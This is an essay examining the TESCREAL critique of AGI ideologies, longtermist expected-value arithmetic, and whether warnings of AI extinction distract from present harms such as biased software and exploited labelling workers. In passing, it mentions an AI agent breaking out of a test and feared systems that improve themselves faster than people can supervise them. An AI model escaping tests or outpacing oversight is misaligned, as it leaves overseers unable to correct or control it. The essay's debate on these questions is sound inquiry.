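Geraci and Thelot trace talk of superintelligent machines to religion, while the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres trace it to eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity by controlling who has children. Gebru and Torres set out their case in "The TESCREAL bundle", published in the journal First Monday in April 2024. Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* explains that Torres coined the acronym while the two were writing the paper, to avoid repeating the names of transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism.

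In outline, Gebru and Torres argue as follows:

1. The seven movements share members, money and history, so they belong together as one bundle.
2. They inherit aims and attitudes from the Anglo-American eugenics of the 20th century.
3. They motivate the race to build AGI.
4. The race harms marginalised groups and concentrates power.
5. Researchers should therefore give up on AGI and build systems for defined tasks, which they can test for safety.

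*The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025), a summary of Gebru and Torres's paper, describes the paper's evidence as writings by leading figures, investigative reporting on money and personal connections, and histories of eugenics and transhumanism. Gebru and Torres do not claim that everyone who works on AGI shares the ideology, and they accept that many researchers are unaware of it.

### Shared people, money and history

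Some people belong to several of the movements. Bostrom and Yudkowsky took part in extropianism. Bostrom later co-founded the World Transhumanist Association and became a leading longtermist, while Yudkowsky founded the rationalist forum LessWrong. Goertzel, another former extropian, wrote *A Cosmist Manifesto*. Torres compares the movements to suburbs that have spread until the boundaries between them are no longer visible.

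The money is easier to trace. *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, Globaia's illustrated summary of the paper, lists the main payments. Thiel gave over $1.6 million to Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, and he agreed to invest in DeepMind after its co-founder Demis Hassabis approached him following the 2010 Singularity Summit. Open Philanthropy, the largest effective altruist funder, gave OpenAI $30 million. Anthropic raised $704 million within a year of its founding, $500 million of it from the companies of Sam Bankman-Fried, a prominent effective altruist. Globaia also lists a $5.16 million grant under Musk's company xAI, but the money went to the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit whose director advises xAI.

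Torres counts anyone linked to more than one of the movements as a "TESCREAList". This definition is easy to meet, because Torres also describes extropianism, singularitarianism and cosmism as variations of transhumanism, so every extropian qualifies. Torres's examples are also mostly leaders and donors, who are more likely than ordinary members to have ties to several groups. Ozy Brennan objects that many effective altruists worry about AI without accepting transhumanism. Brennan's Asterisk essay, *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, accuses Torres of treating everyone who holds one of these beliefs as if they held them all. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, says he has never met a cosmist.

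James Hughes and Eli Sennesh go further in their 2023 essay "Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL", calling the critique a conspiracy theory that relies on guilt by association and lumps together philosophies that contradict one another. Hughes directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a left-leaning futurist organisation, and Sennesh is a neuroscience researcher. They were still disputing the acronym in 2025, on Bungacast's *Are we living in fast times*.

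They are right about the contradictions. Extropians regarded progress as a duty and wanted free markets to steer it, for example, whereas some longtermists want to slow AI down because it could cause human extinction. But "conspiracy theory" is unfair, since Gebru and Torres rely on public statements and reported investments, and their argument doesn't depend on a secret plan. Brennan also grants that the acronym picks out something real. People who disagree about AI often share the assumptions that human minds aren't unique, that the future will soon get very strange, and that humanity's descendants should spread through space. The evidence supports what *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) calls "distinct but overlapping communities", but not a single ideology whose members all believe the same things.

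### The inheritance from eugenics

Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" in 1883. He and his followers wanted people with supposedly good heredity to have more children and others to have fewer or none. California forcibly sterilised people from 1909 to 1979, and Nazi Germany used California's programme as a model. Gebru and Torres call this the first wave. They date a second wave to the 1990s, when genetic engineering seemed to offer a way to alter people within a single generation, and its supporters presented it as a matter of personal choice. They place the TESCREAL movements in this second wave.

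The critique's main historical link to eugenics is the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. This is good evidence about where transhumanism came from, but it is little evidence about the other movements. John Maynard Keynes was a director of the same society, but few people would call Keynesian economics a form of eugenics. Effective altruism began as an effort to reduce global poverty, and it is connected to Huxley only through transhumanists who joined later. Rejecting a movement's claims because of its origins would also be the genetic fallacy, unless the original mistakes persist in what its members now believe or do.

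Gebru and Torres argue that they do survive. In 1996 Bostrom wrote a racist email to the extropian list claiming that Black people are less intelligent than white people. He apologised in 2023 and repudiated the email, but Torres objects that he never withdrew the claim itself. Gebru and Torres also cite support for the work of Charles Murray, who co-wrote *The Bell Curve*, a 1994 book that linked intelligence to race. Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, described an internal scheme that scored members of the community and subtracted points for an IQ below 120.

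One piece of their evidence is weaker than it looks. Torres quotes a passage in which Bostrom lists as a possible existential risk that less intellectually gifted people will have more children until humanity becomes "less brainy but more fertile". In the original 2002 paper, Bostrom goes on to say that IQ scores had been rising, and that natural evolution is too slow for such a trend to matter before other developments overtake it.

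The examples show that some influential people have held racist views or ranked others by IQ. Gebru and Torres make the broader claim that such attitudes are widespread in the movement to build AGI. To establish this, they would need to survey people in AI research and compare them with engineers or academics who have no interest in AGI.

The resemblance in aims is harder to dismiss, because eugenicists and transhumanists both want to improve human abilities. Transhumanists usually reply that they would let people choose, whereas eugenicists used force. But someone still has to decide which traits count as improvements, and private choices can together affect the rest of society. If most parents selected embryos without a particular disability, the few people born with it might find less support and more prejudice. This is a serious objection to genetic enhancement, but it has little bearing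 on a company that trains language models.

Tech Policy Press' *Digital eugenics and the extinction of humanity* applies the charge more directly to AI. It uses "digital eugenics" to mean replacing biological people altogether, either by uploading human minds or by building an AI "successor species". Jezos and bayeslord, who have no allegiance to biological life, are a clear example. Anyone who thinks superior machines should replace people has kept the worst idea in eugenics, that some beings deserve to replace others because they rank higher. Thiel, by contrast, wants to keep his body, and most people who warn about superintelligence do so because they don't want humanity replaced.

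### Intelligence as a single quantity

*Whose Safety?* (2026), which applies Gebru and Torres's critique to anti-Black racism, claims that the bundle relies on the first eugenicists' conception of IQ. The history of intelligence testing gives this claim some support. The French psychologist Alfred Binet designed his 1905 test to find schoolchildren who needed extra help and warned against treating the score as fixed. In the United States, Henry Goddard and Lewis Terman, who supported eugenics, adapted the test and treated it as a measure of inborn ability. Early AGI researchers knew about this background. According to Globaia, contributors to the first book on AGI (2007) noted that the dispute over *The Bell Curve* had helped make general intelligence an unpopular subject.

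The case for treating intelligence as a single quantity comes from a correlation that Charles Spearman reported in 1904. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and Spearman called the common factor *g*. Later studies have confirmed the correlation many times. But it describes differences between people, and gives no reason to think that a machine that plays chess well will also translate well, or that mice, people and machines can all be ranked on one scale.

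The growth argument mostly doesn't need a single scale of intelligence. Cunningham and colleagues model growth in the software's efficiency, not its intelligence. The feedback loop works if AI gets better at AI research, whatever happens to its other abilities. Superintelligence doesn't have to mean a high score on one scale either. If a machine beats every person at each of a thousand tasks, it ranks higher however one weights the tasks. A single scale becomes necessary only when the machine is better at some tasks and worse at others.

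Chalmers's proportionality thesis does need a scale of intelligence, because it compares percentage increases in intelligence. The same is true of the suggestion that superintelligence would be as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. If intelligence can't be measured on such a scale, those claims lose their meaning, but AI research could still accelerate rapidly.

Critics also object on moral grounds that when people are ranked by intelligence, high scorers tend to treat the ranking as a measure of human worth. The growth argument doesn't commit anyone to that view, since a person can expect machines to surpass humans at mathematics and still think a human life matters more than any machine.

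### Bostrom's hundred million lives

Torres considers longtermism the most dangerous part of the bundle because of its arithmetic. In "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority" (2013), Bostrom supposes that Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time. If each of them lives for 100 years, the number of future lives is

10⁹ people × 10⁹ years / 10² years per life = 10¹⁶ lives

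A millionth of a percentage point is a probability of 10⁻⁸. Reducing the risk of extinction by that much is therefore worth

10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ expected lives

or a hundred million. And 10¹⁶ is a modest estimate by Bostrom's standards. Counting digital people in computer simulations throughout the accessible universe, he arrives at 10⁵⁸. With that number, a reduction of 10⁻⁴⁸ is worth more than the lives of all 1.3 billion people whom Torres counts as living in poverty.

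William MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism, makes the same point with pictures. According to The New Republic's *The Heavy Price of Longtermism*, he fills three pages of a book with human figures that each stand for ten billion future people.

In TIME's summary, Gebru and Torres argue that accepting this arithmetic predisposes people to tolerate terrible means if they make a good outcome slightly more likely. Torres asks what could be "off the table" for someone protecting a paradise of astronomical value.

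One longtermist reply is that hardly anyone relies on tiny probabilities. Brennan points out that people who work on AI risk generally expect advanced AI before 2100 and don't devote their lives to a one-in-a-billion chance. If the risk from AI is one in ten, as Ord estimated, lowering it by one percentage point would save an expected 80 million of the eight billion people now alive, nearly as many lives as in Bostrom's example. Anyone who accepts Ord's estimate therefore has a strong reason to act, even if they don't count future people.

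Philosophers sympathetic to longtermism also treat the extreme cases as a problem to solve. Brennan cites "A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values", by Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas. Suppose someone has a guaranteed benefit and can swap it for a 99 percent chance of a benefit a thousand times as large, then keep swapping on the same terms. Each trade looks sensible, but after about 2,300 of them the chance of getting anything is one in ten billion. To avoid this result, one has to either refuse a trade that looks as good as the previous one or deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, A must be better than C. The critics have found a real difficulty, but rejecting longtermism doesn't remove it.

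Brennan adds that caring about future people is common sense. Most of the harm from climate change will fall on people not yet born, and few would say that this makes the harm unimportant. Effective altruist funders also divide their money between helping present and future people, because the best opportunities in any one area run out. Since human reasoning is fallible, someone who concludes that an atrocity would save the world is much more likely to be wrong than right.

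In another paper, Thorstad disputes the number of future lives. If humanity faces the same risk of extinction *r* in every century, those who survive this one can expect only (1 − *r*)/*r* further centuries. If *r* is one in six, Ord's estimate of the total existential risk over the next hundred years, they can expect five. Bostrom's assumptions give a billion lives per century, so the expected number of future lives is about five billion, and reducing the risk by 10⁻⁸ is worth 50 lives instead of a hundred million.

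To reach 10¹⁶, humanity would have to survive ten million centuries, so the risk would have to fall to about one in ten million per century or lower and stay there. Longtermists often reply that the present is unusually dangerous and that the risk will fall once people settle other planets or build a friendly superintelligence. They may be right, but the enormous numbers then depend on a contested forecast about technology.

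It is also hard to know whether an action raises or lowers such a small risk. If a donation is as likely to raise the risk by 10⁻⁸ as to lower it by the same amount, its expected value is zero, however many people might live in the future. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million hoping to make AI safer, but the grant may have made AI less safe if it mainly helped OpenAI start a race.

The critics are right that some people have taken the arithmetic literally. In a 2022 interview, the economist Tyler Cowen offered Bankman-Fried a hypothetical bet, which he could keep repeating, with a 51 percent chance of doubling the world and a 49 percent chance of destroying it. Bankman-Fried said he would keep playing, provided that the new worlds really added value. After ten rounds, the expected number of worlds is 1.02¹⁰, or about 1.2, but the chance that anything is left is about 0.1 percent. He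 was later sentenced to 25 years in prison for fraud. Brennan replies that effective altruists universally condemned the fraud. Although one man's crime doesn't show what the others would do, it illustrates why a rule against harming people should hold even when a calculation seems to favour breaking it.

Torres's other example is Yudkowsky, who has endorsed air strikes on data centres to stop the development of AGI, even at some risk of nuclear war. Brennan says Yudkowsky was describing how countries might enforce an international treaty, and notes that governments have weighed the risk of nuclear war against other dangers since 1945. Someone certain that AGI would kill everyone alive could accept that risk without caring about future generations. But when asked how many people may die to prevent AGI, Yudkowsky answered that there should be enough survivors to rebuild the population, because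 there would still be "a chance of reaching the stars". For someone who cared only about present people, a war that left so few survivors would be almost as bad as extinction, so Torres's reading seems correct here.

### What drives the race

In *TESCREAL*, a later reference entry, Torres calls these ideologies the root cause of the race to AGI. The best evidence is that people who took superintelligence seriously helped create DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, which are now trying to build it. Shane Legg, who suggested the term "artificial general intelligence" for the 2007 book Goertzel co-edited, co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman in 2010. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* influenced Musk, who called AGI the biggest existential threat and helped found OpenAI in 2015. Former OpenAI staff then started Anthropic with money mostly from people close to effective altruism.

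But the ambition is older than the movements. In 1955, more than thirty years before the first extropian organisation, the scientists who planned the first workshop on AI wanted machines that could do the most advanced kinds of human thinking. The philosopher Seth Lazar calls the TESCREAL account "highly polemical" and says it ignores many other strands in the history of AI. The Chinese company DeepSeek also says it is pursuing AGI, and it has no obvious connection with any of the seven movements, although it may be following the American companies' example.

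The reasons for founding a company may also differ from the reasons it keeps going. Bankman-Fried's companies supplied 71 percent of the money Anthropic raised in its first year. By the summer of 2026, Anthropic's annualised revenue was more than ninety times the total raised that year, so it would have a strong financial reason to continue even if its founders lost interest in the far future. Torres grants that Microsoft and Google want profits but considers the ideology "no less integral". Nobody has measured how much the profit motive and the ideology each contribute. The ideology probably did a lot to start the race in the 2010s, but it explains much less of the spending today.

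The people Gebru and Torres group together openly disagree about the AI race, which is a harder problem for their critique. Andreessen, who has described himself as a TESCREAList, wants no restraints on AI. Buterin, whom Torres also calls a TESCREAList, has proposed a way to cut the world's computing power almost to nothing in an emergency. Yudkowsky wants to stop the research. AlgorithmWatch's figures suggest that by 2024 the same circles were also funding safety on a large scale, with Open Philanthropy having directed $336 million to alignment research.

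Torres replies that accelerationists and "doomers" are having a family quarrel. Both believe that advanced technology can bring about a magnificent future, and they disagree only about whether AGI built soon would deliver it or kill everyone first. Molly White similarly argues in *Effective obfuscation* (Citation Needed) that both sides take the arrival of a super-powerful AI for granted. Brennan partly agrees, and compares the two camps to Republicans and Democrats, who disagree about most policies but share a commitment to elections and free speech.

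The comparison also shows the limits of Torres's answer. We can't tell whether someone will build AGI or try to ban it just from knowing that they are a TESCREAList, much as we can't tell how someone will vote on taxes just from knowing that they believe in elections. Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, so Torres is much closer to Yudkowsky on this question than Yudkowsky is to Andreessen. The similarities in TESCREALists' beliefs help explain why so many people in Silicon Valley think AGI is important. To explain why some of them race to build it, we also need to know how dangerous they think it is and what they stand to gain.

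Some critics attribute arguments to TESCREAL ideologies that don't depend on them. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) describes Andreessen's claim that slowing AI will lead to deaths as a longtermist obligation. But his examples are deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire, which someone who cares only about people alive today would also want to prevent.

*Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies the same method to Gebru and Torres, tracing their rhetoric to 20th-century theological disputes about determinism and the coming of God's kingdom. Even if that genealogy is accurate, it doesn't refute their claims, just as Huxley's presidency of the Eugenics Society doesn't refute a forecast about AI.

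### Who pays for it

Gebru and Torres document several harms. Workers in Kenya earned as little as $1.32 an hour labelling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for OpenAI's filters, and some said the work had left them mentally scarred. Researchers found child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a collection of five billion images that developers had used to train image generators. The technology chief of Lesan AI, a start-up that translates Ethiopian languages, reported that investors withdrew because they thought OpenAI and Meta had made his company obsolete, even though the big models do poorly in those languages. The largest models also use a lot of energy, and much of the resulting harm falls on communities that already suffer most from climate change.

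These harms are real, and the pursuit of AGI plausibly contributes to some of them. A company that wants one model to do everything needs far more data than anyone can check, and its promise of such a model can draw funding away from a small competitor with a better product for a few languages. Power is also clearly concentrated, because only a few companies can afford the chips.

The link to eugenics is much weaker. Before chatbots existed, social media companies hired poorly paid workers to look at violent material, and they did it to sell advertising. Gebru's earlier work shows that discrimination doesn't require AGI either. In a 2018 study, she and Joy Buolamwini tested commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The error rate reached 34.7 percent for women with darker skin but never exceeded 0.8 percent for men with lighter skin. Companies had built those programs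 for one narrow purpose, not to create a posthuman civilisation. To show that inherited attitudes cause the harm, Gebru and Torres would have to compare companies whose leaders hold those attitudes with companies whose leaders don't but which make similar products.

### Systems for defined tasks

The 2018 study nevertheless supports their recommendation. Because the programs had a defined task, Buolamwini and Gebru could assemble a suitable set of photographs, count the errors for each group and show where the programs failed. A developer can fix such a fault or withdraw the product. Gebru and Torres argue that nobody can test a system this way if it is meant to do anything for anyone. Their example is Galactica, a language model that Meta advertised in 2022 as able to summarise academic papers and solve mathematical problems, among other things. Users soon got it to produce authoritative-sounding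 nonsense, and Meta closed the public demonstration after three days.

This argument requires only three premises: a safety test requires a description of what the system should do and under what conditions, AGI has no such description, and developers shouldn't release powerful systems they can't test. None of these depends on Galton or Huxley, so someone who rejects the whole genealogy can accept all three.

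Others have reached similar conclusions with different arguments. Bender (2026), a linguist at the University of Washington, describes AI research as a collection of specific problems, such as speech processing and theorem proving, with their own conferences and journals. Work on these problems has continued even when AI as an overall goal was out of fashion, so researchers don't need AGI as a goal to make progress. *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) cites Gebru and Torres but, as its title suggests, argues against the goal itself. In 2019 the engineer Eric Drexler proposed that developers could get most of the benefits of superintelligence from many separate AI services, each with a bounded task. He wrote this at the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed and Gebru and Torres include in the TESCREAL bundle.

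The premises are open to challenge. Evaluators can test a general model for particular dangers, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, even if they can't test every use. A hospital can also restrict a general model to writing up doctors' notes and measure its mistakes on that task. General training often improves performance on specific tasks, so a ban on general models could leave some users with worse tools.

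A defined task doesn't guarantee safety either. The sepsis tool that did badly in hospitals had a single purpose, and a program that only finds flaws in software could still do enormous damage if attackers used it. The recommendation works best as a rule that puts the burden of proof on companies. Before selling a system, a company would have to state its intended use and show that it works safely for that use, with separate evidence for each new use. Such a rule would have exposed the sepsis tool's poor performance if regulators had required tests in ordinary hospitals. It would do less about a dangerous model that a company keeps for its own research.

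## Whether talk of superintelligence distracts from present harms

Gebru and Torres blame the pursuit of AGI for harm to workers and minorities. Other critics say that talk of superintelligence does harm even if no one ever builds it. Public attention, funding and legislative time are limited, so if more goes to the risk of human extinction, less remains for discrimination, surveillance, abuse of workers and pollution.

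Critics repeated this argument often in September 2026, after a researcher resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone. Lennard (2026) complains in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that people who think only of apocalypse or redemption overlook data centres and AI weapons while executives get rich. Later that autumn, according to Fakti.bg's *AI Should Not Be Reduced to a National Security Issue*, Gebru said on CNN that talk of future autonomous machines and geopolitical rivalry draws attention away from algorithmic discrimination and the power of a few companies.

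Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, makes a moral complaint that would hold even if concern about superintelligence took no attention away from present harms. In a passage that Belshaw reposts in *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*, she lists people whom AI already threatens, including low-wage workers, Black people, women and disabled people. She argues that if society waits for a danger that also reaches the most privileged person in the world, it implies that the earlier threats didn't matter. This is a fair criticism of a government that ignores biased software for years and then hurries to prevent extinction, but it isn't a reason against preventing extinction, which would kill the people on her list too.

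### The argument step by step

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, collect versions of the distraction argument from the press and reconstruct it roughly as follows:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI increases hype and investment, helps technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, lets companies direct discussion towards future risks, and leads politicians to write laws about future AI.
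2. If such talk has these effects, it distracts from the real harms of today's AI.
3. Therefore it distracts from those harms.

They doubt much of premise 1. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT explains the rise better than fear of extinction does. Tobacco and energy executives also dominated policy debates, and usually played risks down. In 2024 whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI used restrictive agreements to keep employees from warning regulators about safety risks, which would be odd if the company wanted the public to dwell on those risks.

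Swoboda and colleagues go too far, though, when they write that there is no evidence that talk of existential risk increases investment. Musk's fear of AGI was one reason he helped found OpenAI, and people close to effective altruism supplied most of Anthropic's early money. These cases don't explain the boom of 2023, but they show that fear of AI can attract funding.

Premise 2 is weaker, because it assumes that attention to one danger comes out of attention to another. Suppose a parliamentary committee spends 100 hours a year on AI, all on present harms, and then starts to spend a fifth of its AI time on extinction. If the total stays at 100 hours, the committee spends 80 on present harms, 20 fewer than before. If alarm about extinction leads it to spend 150 hours on AI, it spends 120 on present harms, 20 more than before. In general, when extinction takes a share *s* of the time, the time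 spent on present harms falls unless the total grows by at least *s*/(1 − *s*), or 25 percent in this example. The distraction argument is therefore strongest where total attention to AI is hardest to increase.

A 2023 *Nature* editorial urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price asks why people can't care about both present and future dangers. The two also overlap. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that present harms can make other existential risks worse. For example, if fake videos destroy trust in public officials, a government will find it harder to manage a deadly pandemic. Some rules would help with both kinds of danger. A duty to report serious incidents could expose a discriminatory hiring program as well as an AI agent that broke out of a test.

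Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs remain. Removing biased and toxic text from training data may reduce discrimination, but a researcher who fears a superintelligence with the wrong goals may think it does nothing about that danger. They also consider the suggestion that nobody needs to study superintelligence, because AI becomes dangerous only through people's recklessness, ignorance or malice, which society should be tackling anyway. They reply that it's hard to tell which of these failings matter most without studying the extreme scenarios.

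They conclude that the claims of distraction are largely unsupported. One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in AI development in 2023. His affiliation doesn't make their reasoning wrong. Their examples of laws end in 2024, however, so they leave out much that has happened since.

### Public concern

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether stories about extinction make people worry less about AI's immediate harms. Their paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants. Through the survey platform Prolific, they recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and 4,800 more Americans in June. They balanced the samples for gender and political ideology.

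Hoes and Gilardi had one group of participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a catastrophic risk. A second group read about AI's immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style would not affect the groups' reactions. Depending on the experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

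The table gives the effect of the catastrophic headlines, in points on the rating scale. The earlier figures for capability come from February, and the earlier figures for likelihood and impact come from May. "Significant" means the effect remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

| What participants rated | Scale | Earlier experiment | June experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
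| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28, significant | +0.25, significant |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18, significant | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but did not consistently make them less worried about anything else. Participants in June also thought AI was both more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

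The drop of 0.42 points in May fits the distraction argument, and it narrowly missed significance after the correction (*p* = 0.051). In June, with a larger sample, Hoes and Gilardi found a small rise instead. Their *p*-value for that rise implies a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.2 to +0.4, so any real drop among the June participants was probably no more than a fifth of a point on a ten-point scale. But those participants were all American, and only the May experiment included Britons, so a larger drop in Britain remains possible.

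The experiments also had participants read five headlines and answer questions straight away, which can't show the effect of years of coverage. And participants could give every harm the top rating, whereas a newspaper editor has to choose one story for the front page.

Supporters of the result have sometimes overstated it. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, concludes that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes says more cautiously that discussion of long-term risks doesn't automatically come at the expense of present ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people see AI, treats the experiments as evidence against the idea that talk of extinction simply distracts individuals, but leaves open whether it affects funding, regulators' attention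 or who counts as an expert.

Campaigners have a practical reason to keep talking about present harms. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and report that those about jobs, relationships or mental health raise concern about AI. They also say that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public engagement. The researchers work for campaigning and policy organisations, and their study tests what moves the public rather than repeating the Zurich experiments. If they are right, even someone who cares only about extinction might engage the public better by talking first about chatbots that harm teenagers.

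### Money for research

There is much less evidence about funding. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis which found that AI ethics organisations were still receiving funds while concern about extinction grew. That rules out a collapse in their funding, but these organisations might have grown faster without that concern.

Open Philanthropy's grants for alignment research took money from research on discrimination only if Open Philanthropy would otherwise have funded that research. The effective altruist donations that Thorstad traces had previously gone to global health and development, so the people who lost most may be patients in poor countries who had never used an AI system.

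*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, an essay on AI and the global South, argues that wealthy people in the North who focus on extinction want to minimise future suffering but overlook suffering that already exists.

The promise of superintelligence may draw more money away from other AI work than the fear of it does. The investors who gave up on Lesan AI, the translation start-up, could have done so without believing that AI might kill anyone. O'Sullivan's worry that other kinds of AI research lose people and funds also applies mainly to the promise, so banning talk of extinction would not address that loss.

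To isolate the effect of the fear of extinction, researchers would have to follow individual funders over time and find out what each one cut when it began to pay for work on that risk. They would also need to count the people working in each field, because a doctoral student who chooses alignment can't spend the same years on discrimination, even if both fields have plenty of money.

### Laws

A legislature's time is the hardest of the three resources to expand, so one would most expect distraction there. There is little sign of it in California. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content, but he vetoed a bill on catastrophic risks from the largest models. OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed the vetoed bill. According to Swoboda and colleagues, Newsom said it could burden the state's companies and overlooked smaller, specialised models that might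 prove just as disruptive.

In September 2025 Newsom signed a narrower law that requires the largest developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. Trade groups opposed it, though Anthropic supported it. Two weeks later he signed a law that requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. So warnings about catastrophe led to regulation that much of the industry didn't want, and the same legislature still addressed a present harm. But California is only one state, and nobody knows which other bills its legislators would have passed without the concern about superintelligence.

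National politicians have also heard the critics' argument. A House of Lords committee said that fears of human extinction were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from cyber attacks, child sexual exploitation material, terrorist content and disinformation. It considered catastrophe less likely but couldn't rule it out. Biden's 2023 order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs as well as the large future models that O'Sullivan complains about.

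The White House accord of September 2026 fits the distraction argument better, because it does little about biased hiring software or polluting power plants. But the administration dislikes regulation, and without the alarm over superintelligence it would more likely have signed nothing than required tests for discrimination.

Gebru now objects to the speed of legislation as well as its subject. According to MDZ's *Por qué el discurso apocalíptico de la IA es una cortina de*, she says politicians rely on companies' press releases instead of consulting mathematicians. She thinks the time between a technical announcement and a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders keeps shrinking, and that the haste produces badly drafted laws. She may well be right, but this is hard to reconcile with the idea that talk of extinction helps companies escape regulation, since a company seeking to avoid it would not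 welcome a hasty bill from Sanders.

Fear of extinction can help people who object to present harms. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* predicts that the warnings of September may well lead to pauses in data centre construction, which nearby residents want because of their water and electricity bills. Futrelle's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (2026), in the left-wing magazine The Nation, argues that people should be afraid and regulate aggressively. But Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, fears that if regulators plan for a fantasy, "we lose sight of where the real power lies". Whether he is right depends on what a law requires. A law that covers only machines nobody has built can leave AI companies unaffected, but requiring them to open today's models to inspection reduces their power now.

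### Whose expertise counts

The researcher whose resignation set off the September debate was Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic. He wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives" and that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The post drew more than 125 million views, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up*. (A view on X can be one person scrolling past, so the number of readers was surely lower.)

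Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 percent. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* reports that both men said current models pose no such danger. They fear systems that improve themselves faster than people can supervise them.

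On the BBC's Newsnight, Geoffrey Hinton called Hubinger's estimate "not unreasonable", and the presenter replied, "Wow. Oh my god." In an October 2026 essay for Prospect, the science writer Philip Ball treats this exchange as typical. He argues that journalists assume the people who make AI know best what it will do to the world, and rarely ask where their numbers come from. He quotes Bender, who objects to "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". In her view, journalists believe insiders too readily, whether they promise wonders or predict doom, and ignore critics or put them in a "sceptics box". She wants many different kinds of expertise to counter the companies' power.

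Critics did get airtime. Thomas Dekeyser, who wrote a history of people refusing machines, appeared in NPR's *Could AI kill us all?* (2026). But the interview supports part of Bender's complaint. The presenter began with Coxon's warning, and they discussed water supplies and electricity bills only after Dekeyser turned the conversation to present harms. He was commenting on a subject that an insider had chosen. One interview proves little, and showing how common this is would require counting guests, questions and minutes across many programmes.

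People who train models know how quickly the models improve and see systems that the public doesn't, but they have no special knowledge of epidemics, nuclear command or power grids. The AI researcher Gary Marcus says in Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* that most insiders who predict doom know very little about the fields in which they expect it to happen. He thinks Coxon exaggerates what AI will do soon but gives a plausible account of how people at the leading companies think. By the same standard, a linguist such as Bender isn't an authority on epidemics either. Her argument supports hearing from more kinds of experts better than it supports believing the critics.

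Ball is harsher in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026) than in his later essay. He says that most of the industry's predictions have been wrong and that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators. Insiders' dates have often been wrong, and people who spend all day among believers may well lose perspective. But METR could measure the acceleration at Anthropic only because it had inside access. It seems sensible to trust insiders more on what they have observed than on what they expect, and Hubinger's 10 percent is an expectation. So is Coxon's warning about what the pressure to race will do later, since he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors.

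Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) argues that insiders who call their products deadly are in effect saying that their work is supremely important and needs unprecedented investment. This does not explain Coxon well, because he left after four months and would have had to stay six to receive any shares. Big Technology adds that the warnings lead politicians to call for hearings and pauses just as both companies prepare to go public. It also notes that whistleblowers have their own interests, since they can look forward to podcasts, book deals and jobs with campaign groups.

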